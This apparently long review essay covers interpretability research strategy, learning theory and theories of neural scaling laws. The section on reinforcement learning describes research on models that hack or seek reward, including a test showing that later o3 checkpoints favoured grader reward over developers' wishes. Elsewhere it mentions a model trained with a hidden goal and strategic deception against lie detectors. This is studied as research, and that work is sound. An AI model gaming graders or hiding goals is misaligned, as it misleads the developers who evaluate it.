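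The history of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment gives Ngo some support. Nanda, Engels and colleagues present it as a good example of research guided by a proxy task, but they also report that it began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told them that objective tasks help as a final check but not much during the research. The DeepMind team attributes his success partly to good judgment and partly to his early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. Both explanations are plausible, but they make it harder to use the case as an argument for guiding research by proxy tasks.

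A related worry is that measuring progress by practical tasks will displace the goal of understanding. The DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious reverse-engineering, like all other work, by its results on tasks. Under that rule, a researcher who correctly explains part of a network but can't yet use the explanation gets no credit. The team doesn't consider very small language models a promising place to start and holds projects on them to a higher standard, although the field's most complete explanations come from small networks. Ngo draws a parallel with early AI researchers, who in his account were trying to understand cognition. He says deep learning succeeded when the field put that aside to improve scores that were easier to read, though he admits that it's easy to make history fit a theory afterwards.

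### How the pragmatists reply

Nanda, Engels and colleagues answer that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In work by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Researchers can also test an explanation by checking what it predicts. Some whom the team supervised noticed that a model trained to reason and the base model it came from differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They guessed that the base model could already reconsider a step but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence for their guess. That evidence would have been hard to get by examining the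 model's circuits.

The team accepts that people can optimize a proxy too hard. A lie detector might get a perfect score by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore recommends checking regularly whether the task still tracks the real goal. The advice is sensible, but it relies on researchers noticing what their task leaves out, and Gao expects deeper understanding to help with that.

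The disagreement about curiosity-driven research is smaller than it first looks. The team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, says its own members disagree about how much of it there should be, and wants some of the field to continue with it. But it thinks too many researchers already choose such work because they enjoy it. It suggests exploring openly for about two weeks, then deciding deliberately whether to continue. Others who joined the discussion with Ngo defended incremental work more generally, arguing that most progress happens that way and that it can greatly reduce the risks from AI without solving alignment.

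Goodfire pursues both kinds of research. Cammarata wants to return to what he sees as the field's original approach, studying a network's own neurons and circuits, but with AI agents running the experiments on a very large scale. *Models know when they're reward hacking*, which the company published in September 2026, describes probes that use a model's activations to detect when it is earning a reward by cheating. The probes need little enough computation to run in real time, and they don't require an explanation of how the model decides to cheat.

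If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, the DeepMind team was too pessimistic about superposition, the first obstacle on its list. Researchers would still have to deal with components that take over when others are ablated, and with reasoning that runs through thousands of randomly chosen tokens. AI agents might greatly reduce the effort this takes. The DeepMind team also wants to automate interpretability, and says it would welcome even a very complicated method from the ambitious camp that beat the simple ones on a task that matters.

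## Can theory predict how a network learns?

Theory can predict some coarse features of learning quite accurately, such as the learning rate that will suit a wider model or the curvature at which training settles. It can't yet predict which concepts or circuits a language model will form.

Simon and colleagues base their case for learning mechanics on five lines of evidence. Some networks are simple enough to solve exactly, and others become simple in the limit of infinite size. Experiments have repeatedly found regularities, including the scaling laws that relate loss to size and data. Theorists have worked out how to choose some training settings, and networks trained in different ways often end up similar. Most researchers in this area seek average-case predictions that experiments can test, and far fewer seek worst-case guarantees.

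### Strong patterns first

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. The smallest has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₂w₁x. Let a be the product w₁w₂, and suppose the correct output is sx, so that a should end up equal to s. If the inputs have an average squared size of 1, the loss is ½(s − a)². With a very small learning rate, the weights change almost continuously:

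dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

By the product rule, a changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so the square of each is a. This gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor a keeps growth slow while a is close to zero, and the factor s − a stops it at the target. Starting from a₀, the network reaches half its target at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). A network with a single weight would instead follow da/dt = s − a and reach half its target in the same time whatever the target was.

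| Network | Time to half of s = 4 | Time to half of s = 1 | Progress on s = 1 when s = 4 is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, a₀ = 0.001 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 0.8% |
| Two weights, a₀ = 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 22% |
| One weight, a₀ = 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |

The second layer therefore makes the network learn strong patterns before weak ones, and small starting weights separate the two much more sharply.

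In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that a linear network with full matrices can split into many independent equations of this kind. Each s is then a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, and it measures how strongly one combination of inputs goes with one combination of outputs. The split is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights already line up with the task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that extra layers, weight decay and noise from small batches of data strengthen the preference for strong patterns. Some researchers think this preference helps networks generalize, because the strong patterns are more likely to be signal than noise.

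Text doesn't meet these conditions, since words are heavily correlated. A linear network also can't let one part of a text determine how much another part counts, as an attention head does. Nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first, and the method that Kunin and colleagues applied to modular addition gives a similar sequence of steps. But for a language model, nobody can list the patterns and their strengths that would replace s.

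One part of the calculation does carry over to transformers. In the two-weight network, w₁² and w₂² always grow at the same rate, so their difference stays constant during training. This follows from a symmetry, since doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output the same. Attention has a comparable symmetry. Rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change how well they match, and this also keeps a quantity computed from the weights constant. These conservation laws hold exactly only for infinitely small training steps, and real training breaks them slightly, in ways theorists can predict. The laws restrict which values the weights can reach, but they don't determine what an attention head will attend to.

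Theorists have also solved some nonlinear cases. For example, when the correct output depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, a nonlinear network can find those directions and provably needs fewer examples than a method with fixed features. Some models of attention are solvable too. Each of these models covers one mechanism under its own assumptions about the data, and Simon and colleagues say no unified framework has emerged from them.

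### Lazy and rich networks

A very wide network can fit its training data while its internal features hardly change. Suppose the output is a scaled sum of contributions from n hidden neurons, each about 1 in size and random in sign. The sum is usually multiplied by 1/√n to keep the output about 1 in size, because n random contributions add up to about √n. To move the output by 1, training then has to shift each contribution by only 1/√n in a helpful direction. With 10,000 neurons, that is a change of about 1% per neuron.

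This is the lazy regime. Since the weights barely move, a first-order approximation around their starting values θ₀ describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Training then becomes linear regression with fixed features. How much a step on one example x′ changes the output for another example x depends on

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

which theorists call the neural tangent kernel. They can calculate K from the architecture before training starts. If they also know the structure of the data, they can predict the error on new examples for any target function, and experiments match these predictions closely. But the prediction is about a network that learns no features of its own, and it often greatly overestimates how much data a real network needs.

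If the factor is 1/n instead, every contribution has to shift by about 1, as much as its original size. This is the rich regime, where the neurons reorganize around the task. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, Chizat and colleagues showed both regimes by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

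Interpretability depends on networks being rich, because a lazy network contains only slightly adjusted random features. Language models seem to be rich during their main training, though fine-tuning them on a new task may be close to lazy. However, theorists and interpretability researchers mean different things by "feature learning". Theorists require at minimum that the activations for a given input change from their starting values. A network could easily meet that requirement without forming a direction for any concept a person could name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

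Infinite depth is less settled. A transformer adds the output of every layer to the residual stream, so theorists have to shrink each contribution as they add layers. Dividing by the number of layers makes the stream change smoothly with depth, while dividing by its square root makes the stream wander randomly. Transformers scaled in these two ways converge to qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't clear which limit matters more. Theorists could also let the number of attention heads or the length of the text grow. Letting width alone grow is unrealistic, because an infinitely wide network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, while companies increase data and model size together.

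All this work assumes that a real network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. They admit that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. The hypothesis would be false if being finite gave networks some general benefit they couldn't get otherwise. Superposition comes from having too few dimensions, so a theory of the infinite network could leave out what makes the finite one hard to interpret.

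### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The most useful product of this theory is μP (Maximal Update Parameterization), a set of scaling rules that lets engineers find a good learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a large one. Trying many learning rates on the large model itself would take too much compute.

The rules exist because random weights and training steps add up differently. Suppose a hidden neuron has n inputs of size about 1. Its starting weights are about 1/√n in size and have random signs, so the weighted inputs mostly cancel and their total is about 1. Adam, an optimizer common in language model training, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. These moves can all push the total in the same direction, so it changes by about nη. With η = 0.001, the total changes by about 1 for 1,000 inputs. For 10,000 inputs it changes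 by about 10, much more than the starting total, so η has to fall to 0.0001 to keep the change at about 1.

In general, μP writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

where η₀ doesn't depend on width. In the example above, c is −1, but the exponent depends on the optimizer and the type of layer, and similar rules apply to the starting weights. Yang and Hu found that every choice of exponents that avoids both blow-up and trivial behavior leads to a lazy or a rich limit. μP is the choice that keeps feature learning alive as the network grows.

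The μP rules work on transformers trained on language. Yang and colleagues trained transformers of several widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under μP. According to Simon and colleagues, settings tuned on small models remain close to the best for production-size models if both are wide enough.

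Theory doesn't fully explain this success. The proofs concern infinite width, while companies train models whose width is tiny compared with the amount of data. For the method to save money, the best learning rate must also settle quickly as width increases, and the existence of a limit doesn't guarantee this. Three later studies found evidence that a small set of statistics about the weights settles quickly under μP and largely determines the best settings. Other researchers have extended the rules to cover depth. The rules don't provide information about a model's circuits.

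Theory also suggests how to adjust the learning rate when the batch size, the number of examples used in each step, changes. For plain gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the path of training almost unchanged. For Adam and similar optimizers, the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate.

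Choosing the batch size itself is a trade-off between time and cost. In a simple model by McCandlish and colleagues, the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss satisfy

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of each. A run that takes twice the minimum number of steps needs twice the minimum number of examples. Cutting the steps to 1.1 times the minimum raises the examples to 11 times the minimum, which few people would pay for.

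### Why curvature settles near 2 divided by the step size

A standard calculation gives the largest step that gradient descent can take safely. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so one step turns x into (1 − ηS)x. With a step size η of 0.01:

- If S is 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps to the other side of the minimum and gets closer to it.
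- If S is 200, each step multiplies x by −1, and x jumps back and forth forever.
- If S is 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and the jumps grow more than tenfold in 25 steps.

The limit is 2/η, or 200 here. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that training can work even when the curvature doesn't stay below this limit in every direction. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction, typically rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there for the rest of training. They called this the edge of stability.

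In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a small image transformer with a step size of 0.01. When the sharpness reached 200, at around step 2,900, the weights began to jump back and forth along the steepest direction and the loss rose. The sharpness then fell below 200 without intervention, and the jumping died down. This cycle repeated many times, but the loss still fell over longer periods.

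A made-up loss with two weights shows why the sharpness falls:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − y

This describes a valley. The weight x is the position across it, and y is the position along it. The curvature across the valley, or sharpness, is y, so the walls get steeper as y increases. With a step size of 0.01, each step changes y by 0.01(1 − ½x²). The 1 comes from the term −y and makes y rise while x is near zero. Once y passes 200, x starts jumping from wall to wall in growing steps. Because x² is positive on both walls, the ½x² term pushes y down after every jump. When x² exceeds 2, this push is stronger than the upward push from −y, and y falls back below 200. The sharpness therefore oscillates around 200, and x² averages about 2.

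The same thing happens in a real network, except that y stands for all the other weights. Damian and colleagues had found this by expanding the loss to third order, one order further than earlier analyses, which picks up how the curvature itself changes from place to place. Cohen and colleagues then simplified the problem by tracking only the average path and ignoring the individual jumps. When one direction oscillates, the average path follows

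dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½σ²∇S(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, S is the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The first term lowers the loss as usual, and the second lowers the sharpness. σ² takes whatever value keeps S at 2/η. In the valley above, that value is 2. They call such an equation a central flow.

Central flows accurately predicted the smoothed loss over long stretches of training on several practical architectures, for both gradient descent and RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. They also explain why the loss can rise even when training is going well. The measured loss is the loss along the average path plus an amount from the oscillation, and only the first part has to fall steadily. According to the analysis, RMSProp adapts its steps to the local curvature and also moves toward flatter regions where it can take larger steps.

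The central flow is probably the best example of a theory that predicts the training of a realistic network in numerical detail, but it isn't yet a theory of how language models train. Cohen and colleagues used the whole dataset for every step, which nobody does with trillions of words of text. Researchers have seen similar oscillations in training with small batches, but deriving a central flow for that case is still an open problem. Cohen and colleagues also derived their equations by informal reasoning and rely on experiments to justify them.

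The theory also takes the loss function as given. It explains why the sharpness stops rising but not why it rises, which theorists have proved only for deep linear networks. To follow a central flow, you have to keep calculating the gradient and curvature of the actual network, so you can't use it to predict from the training data alone what that network will learn. Simon and colleagues add that it's still unclear why Adam and a newer optimizer, Muon, beat plain gradient descent on large language models.

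### What the first layer becomes sensitive to

Some regularities describe the network that training leaves behind. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found one that relates the first layer's weights W₁ to how the output responds to the input. They call it the neural feature ansatz:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over inputs of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output changes when each input number changes. Suppose a network receives three numbers and its output depends only on the sum of the first two. The gradient then always points along (1, 1, 0), and the right-hand side is proportional to

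| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the ansatz, every neuron in the first layer depends on x₁ + x₂ and not on x₃. The rule is inexact, but it often predicts the layer's most important directions very well. Similar rules hold in deeper layers, and researchers can only partly explain why.

Interpretability researchers would like to get the same information about language models, but the rule has two limitations. It relates two properties of a trained network, so it can't predict either one before training on its own. It also doesn't establish whether neurons are the right units. Rotating a layer's neurons into new combinations changes every neuron but leaves W₁ᵀW₁ unchanged, so the rule identifies which directions the layer reads as a whole, but not how the layer divides them among its neurons.

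He and Su found that each layer of a large language model reduces a measure of the error in predicting the next token by about the same proportion. If each layer left 90% of the error, ten layers would leave about 35%. This suggests that the work is spread evenly over the layers, but it doesn't show what each layer does. In GPT-2 small, for instance, some heads detect a repeated name, while others copy the name that isn't repeated.

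### Which behaviors does reinforcement learning reward?

All of these results assume a fixed set of training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples. It attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run of this kind, with more than 100 million attempts on about 10,500 processors. The model's abilities kept improving as the company added computing power, with no sign of a plateau. Such a trend doesn't show which habits the model picks up during training.

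The changes to the weights may be simple. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights before reinforcement learning from those afterwards. They kept only the strongest part of each difference, a matrix of the form σuvᵀ, which responds to one input direction and produces output along one direction. These parts alone recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, describing this part takes about 8,200 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million for the whole difference.

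The strongest part also changed roughly linearly during training, so Cai and colleagues could extrapolate the end of a run from its beginning. They tested this on 13 language models and 10 training algorithms. Extrapolating made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The method makes a prediction about transformers trained on language, which most of the theory above doesn't do. But it only works once a run has started, and a single direction in the weights doesn't by itself show what behavior it produces.

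Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, starts from behavior instead. It examines why some traits of a model, such as checking its work or reasoning about what the grader will reward, become more common during reinforcement learning. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures behind such changes, and tests it on several models and training setups. It aims to find which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can remove those pressures instead of suppressing the traits.

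An equation from evolutionary biology illustrates the basic effect of selection, although it's much simpler than real training. Let p be the share of attempts that show a trait, and let Δ be the difference in average reward between attempts with the trait and attempts without it. Then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

This produces the same S-shaped growth as the two-weight linear network. If Δ is 0.1, a trait that starts in 10% of attempts reaches half of them at t = 22. One that starts in 0.1% takes until t = 69, and one that never occurs can't grow at all. The model's behaviour before reinforcement learning therefore matters a great deal. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this with its own simplified model and describes "rich-get-richer dynamics". The simple equation leaves out an important complication. All traits share the same weights, so rewarding one may strengthen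 or weaken another.

The Apollo framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 attempts. A trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 chances to earn reward if the attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, but only 10 chances if they are spread over 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere has 10,000 chances in both cases. Trying to work out what the grader will reward is such a strategy. Developers want variety because it makes models more capable, but it might therefore also make the models more focused on reward.

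*Physics of RL*, a post about another toy model, reaches the same hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary between where this reasoning becomes dominant and where it doesn't is almost a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor. A reader of the post objected that working across environments can't be what distinguishes reward-seeking from ordinary skill, since arithmetic is useful almost everywhere too. The objection seems right. Varied training should favor anything that is generally useful, and the toy model can't determine how much of that will be arithmetic and how much will be attention to the grader.

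Reward-seeking is also easy to confuse with reward hacking, but Meinke (2026) distinguishes them in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model hacks its reward if it scores highly by doing something its designers didn't intend. It seeks reward if it reasons about what will score highly and acts on that reasoning. A game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A model that decides against faking a test result because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward while behaving as intended. Counting instances of reward hacking would miss the second model, so a test of the theory has to establish why a model acts as it does.

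Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed such a test in July 2026. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader would reward, which suggests that the training itself had increased reward-seeking.

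The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. One failed replication by a participant in a training course doesn't refute the o3 result, and the two models were trained differently. Under the theory, reward-seeking depends on how varied the training is and how common the trait was beforehand, so either outcome is possible and the theory is hard to test after the fact. Researchers would learn more by measuring both before a run starts and publishing a forecast of how far the trait will spread.

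## Why does performance follow scaling laws?

Researchers have several explanations that produce curves of the right shape, but no experiment has yet shown which one is right for language models. A scaling law relates a network's loss to the resources that went into training it. The most widely used one for language models is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since nobody can predict every next word. A and B set how much a limited model and limited text add to the loss, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

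Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula in 2022 to a set of models known as Chinchilla. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later found that β should be about 0.366, rather than the published 0.285. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the same data and got E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. With these values, the formula gives a loss of about 2.53 for a model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens of text. With ten times as many weights and tokens, the loss falls to 2.13.

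Scaling laws are arguably the most precise regularities researchers have found in large networks, and companies use them to decide how big a model to train. A unified theory should be able to derive them from what happens inside the network. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents in these laws from the data and architecture.

The formula is only an approximation. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size and found that β mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. *Skaling* (2026) tests a modified law. On one large set of training runs, this law cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds, though it barely improved the longest extrapolations. So if a theory yields exactly 0.35, the agreement in the second decimal place is only weak evidence for it.

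### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns many separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, and a network either has it or lacks it. Networks learn the most useful skills first, and the share of tokens that need the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(α+1). If every missing skill costs the same whenever a token needs it, a network with the first n skills has

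remaining loss ∝ sum of k^−(α+1) over all k > n ≈ n^−α/α

where "remaining" means above the minimum. With α = 0.5, doubling the number of skills multiplies the remaining loss by 0.71, so it removes 29%. Halving the loss takes four times as many skills.

If each skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for N is also α. The exponent for text is smaller. A network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, and it takes a lot of text to supply that many examples of a rare skill, so n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)) and the exponent for D is α/(α+1). With α = 0.5, the exponent for D is one-third, and doubling the text removes 21% of the remaining loss.

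The exponent for weights in the Chinchilla data is 0.35, from which this relation predicts 0.26 for text. That is close to the original estimate of 0.285 but well below the corrected 0.37, which the quantization model cannot produce because it always gives text the smaller exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "domino" model, in which learning one skill lets the network start on the next. The domino model gives equal exponents for model size and training steps, which fits published results better. Both models fail if skill use falls exactly as 1/k, because they then predict an exponent of zero for model size.

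Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those with similar gradients, on the assumption that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups were coherent, such as one containing tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. If the groups are skills, their sizes should fall with rank k as k^−(α+1). They measured a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 they expected from how loss falls with model size in the Pythia models.

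They put the uncertainty of the slope at 0.2 or more, so the slope is consistent with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44, which covers almost every exponent proposed for language models. The expected value was also unreliable, because Michaud and colleagues left out the constant E when they fitted the Pythia losses. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including it nearly doubles the exponent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the groups this method finds often don't correspond to skills a person could interpret.

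If the hypothesis were right, it would connect scaling laws directly to interpretability, because a list of a network's skills would be enough to understand the network and would also account for its loss.

### Sudden skills, smooth totals

Each skill in the quantization model appears suddenly, but the total loss falls smoothly because it averages over many skills. With α = 0.5, a network that already has 10,000 skills lowers its remaining loss by only 0.005% when it learns one more. A drop that small would be too small to notice on a graph, even if the network had just gone from failing at a task to doing it perfectly.

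Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 artificial tasks, some much more common than others. Each task was to determine whether a particular three of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. The average loss followed a power law, while the loss on a single task stayed flat and then dropped. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) found that, across 64 similar tasks, the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the drop on the median task.

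The original model treats skills as independent, but real skills often build on one another. In Minniti and colleagues' version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty for a network that already has certain other skills, divided by how often the skill is needed in the data. In one experiment, a task that required two skills improved in two steps, with a plateau between them. Another experiment varied only how often basic skills and harder ones built on them were needed. When the harder skills were needed often enough, the network learned most of them directly instead of starting with the basic ones. A power law can still emerge if, as skills become more specialized, their number grows fast enough relative to the fall in their use.

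On real text, the loss of the Pythia models fell at several model sizes for most tokens, and only some tokens showed a single sharp drop. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are discrete, and concede that a smooth process might explain the same data more simply.

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a task, as Schaeffer and colleagues have argued. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises from 70% to 90%, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers jumps from 3% to 35%. But scoring can't explain the jumps in the artificial tasks above, where the loss itself dropped sharply.

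A developer can predict the next model's loss quite well and still not know what the model will be able to do. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often predicting the training text requires it, but they would need to know which skills the ability depends on.

### Interference between directions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) assumes instead that a large model represents even the rarer features. It represents all of its features imprecisely, because it has more features than dimensions and their directions overlap.

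Two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average. This is because the squares of a direction's m components add up to 1, so each averages 1/m, and its overlap with a second direction is its component along that direction. The average squared overlap is therefore 0.001 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.0005 in 2,000. If the loss comes from this interference, doubling the width halves the loss. Arranging the directions carefully hardly helps when there are many of them. With 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, at least one pair must have a squared overlap of 0.00098 or more.

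Liu and colleagues tested this on small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the networks stored only the most common features, so the loss depended on how often the missing features occurred, as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. It fell faster only when a few features were far more common than the rest.

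They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and its row in the model's final matrix as its direction. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^−0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 for the Chinchilla models.

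These exponents are close to 1, but Shi and colleagues point out that the overlaps describe only the final matrix and don't show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the fitted exponent reflects both width and depth.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the two and add a term for training:

loss = L₀ + a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ

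L₀ is the minimum loss, τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. The training term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the predictions approach the sharply peaked distributions typical of text, the gradients shrink and progress slows. The depth term is based on the assumption that many layers do similar work and that their errors average out.

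A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ weights, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3). Together they give an exponent of one-third for N. If a model sees each piece of text once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, D, so the exponent for D is also one-third. Both predictions are close to the fitted values of 0.35 for N and 0.37 for D. They also imply that halving the remaining loss takes 64 times as much computation, if the developer divides it well between model size and text.

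The match is impressive for a theory that uses no measurements of the text. However, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in their main fits and left out models with too little training. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. They consider the Pythia evidence for the width and depth terms weaker because the family has few model sizes.

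### Exponents from the data

Most theorists have looked for the exponents in the training data instead. In one older account, which *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) helped develop, the data lie near a manifold, a curved surface with d dimensions, and a network approximates the right output at points spread over it. Halving the spacing between points takes 2^d times as many points, or 4 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. The loss therefore falls as a power law whose exponent is proportional to 1/d. This account suits images better than text, since a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious surface. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* presents a model of data that includes both manifolds and quanta as special cases.

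For language, theorists have studied artificial grammars in which phrases are built from smaller phrases. Networks trained on them use longer stretches of context as the amount of text grows. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this observation into a prediction about real text. It relies on two measurements:

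- The uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more context. With n tokens of context, the part that can still be removed is proportional to n^−γ.
- The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^−κ.

In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√D. The model can therefore only make use of context up to the distance where n^−κ equals 1/√D, which gives n = D^(1/(2κ)). Putting this distance into the first relation gives

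remaining loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2κ))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, γ is 0.325 and κ is 0.88. Doubling the context therefore takes 3.4 times as much text and removes 20% of the remaining loss. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both agreed well with the losses of transformers that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on these texts. The theory also implies that the learning curves for different context lengths have the same shape once rescaled using γ and κ, and they largely did.

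The prediction has no adjustable constants, which makes it a stricter test than fitting a curve. But Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks rather than from word counts, because long contexts almost never repeat exactly. Different architectures gave similar values, so γ seems to be a property of the text. The experiments were also small, and the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens.

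*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from word frequencies. If these follow a power law, the vocabulary of a text grows as a power of its length. Under further assumptions, so does the information in the text, and this implies a scaling law.

But the loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks on a graph of about 8,000 randomly connected points, so the data contained no power laws. The loss still followed one, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. Finding power laws in both text and the loss therefore doesn't prove that one causes the other.

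### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations differ most clearly in the exponents they predict and in what should happen when the training text changes.

| Explanation | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | If the text changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model, with α set to 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 | Both exponents change |
| Liu and Gore | 0.33 | 0.33 | Mainly the coefficients change |
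| Cagnetta and colleagues | No prediction | 0.14 to 0.19 | The exponent for D changes |
| Corrected Chinchilla fit | 0.35 | 0.37 | Not tested |

The most direct experiment is to change the text and keep everything else the same. Barkeshli and colleagues came close to this by training on simplified versions of language. The exponent for N was 0.98 when the text contained only the statistics of neighboring word pairs, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer transformer. The exponent for D stayed near 0.5 throughout. The change in the N exponent counts against fixed exponents, and the steady D exponent doesn't fit any of the predictions in the table.

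Neither result is decisive. The networks had only two layers. Liu and Gore's argument for the training term also requires sharply peaked predictions, but the next word in the simplified text is much harder to predict. The training setup may matter too. On ordinary web text, the exponent for N was about 0.35 under standard scaling rules and 0.5 under μP, the rules for reusing a learning rate at larger widths, though other settings also differed.

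Liu and Gore suggest that the theories may describe different stages of training. Early on, predictions are spread over many words and the exponent depends on the text. Later, predictions concentrate on a few words and the exponent approaches one-third. Researchers could check this by tracking the exponent through a single long run on text whose γ and κ they have measured. They would need to treat the constant E the same way throughout. Leaving E out lowers the measured exponent, and Cagnetta and colleagues treated it as negligible when they rescaled their curves, so some of the gap between 0.14 and 0.37 may come from the fitting.

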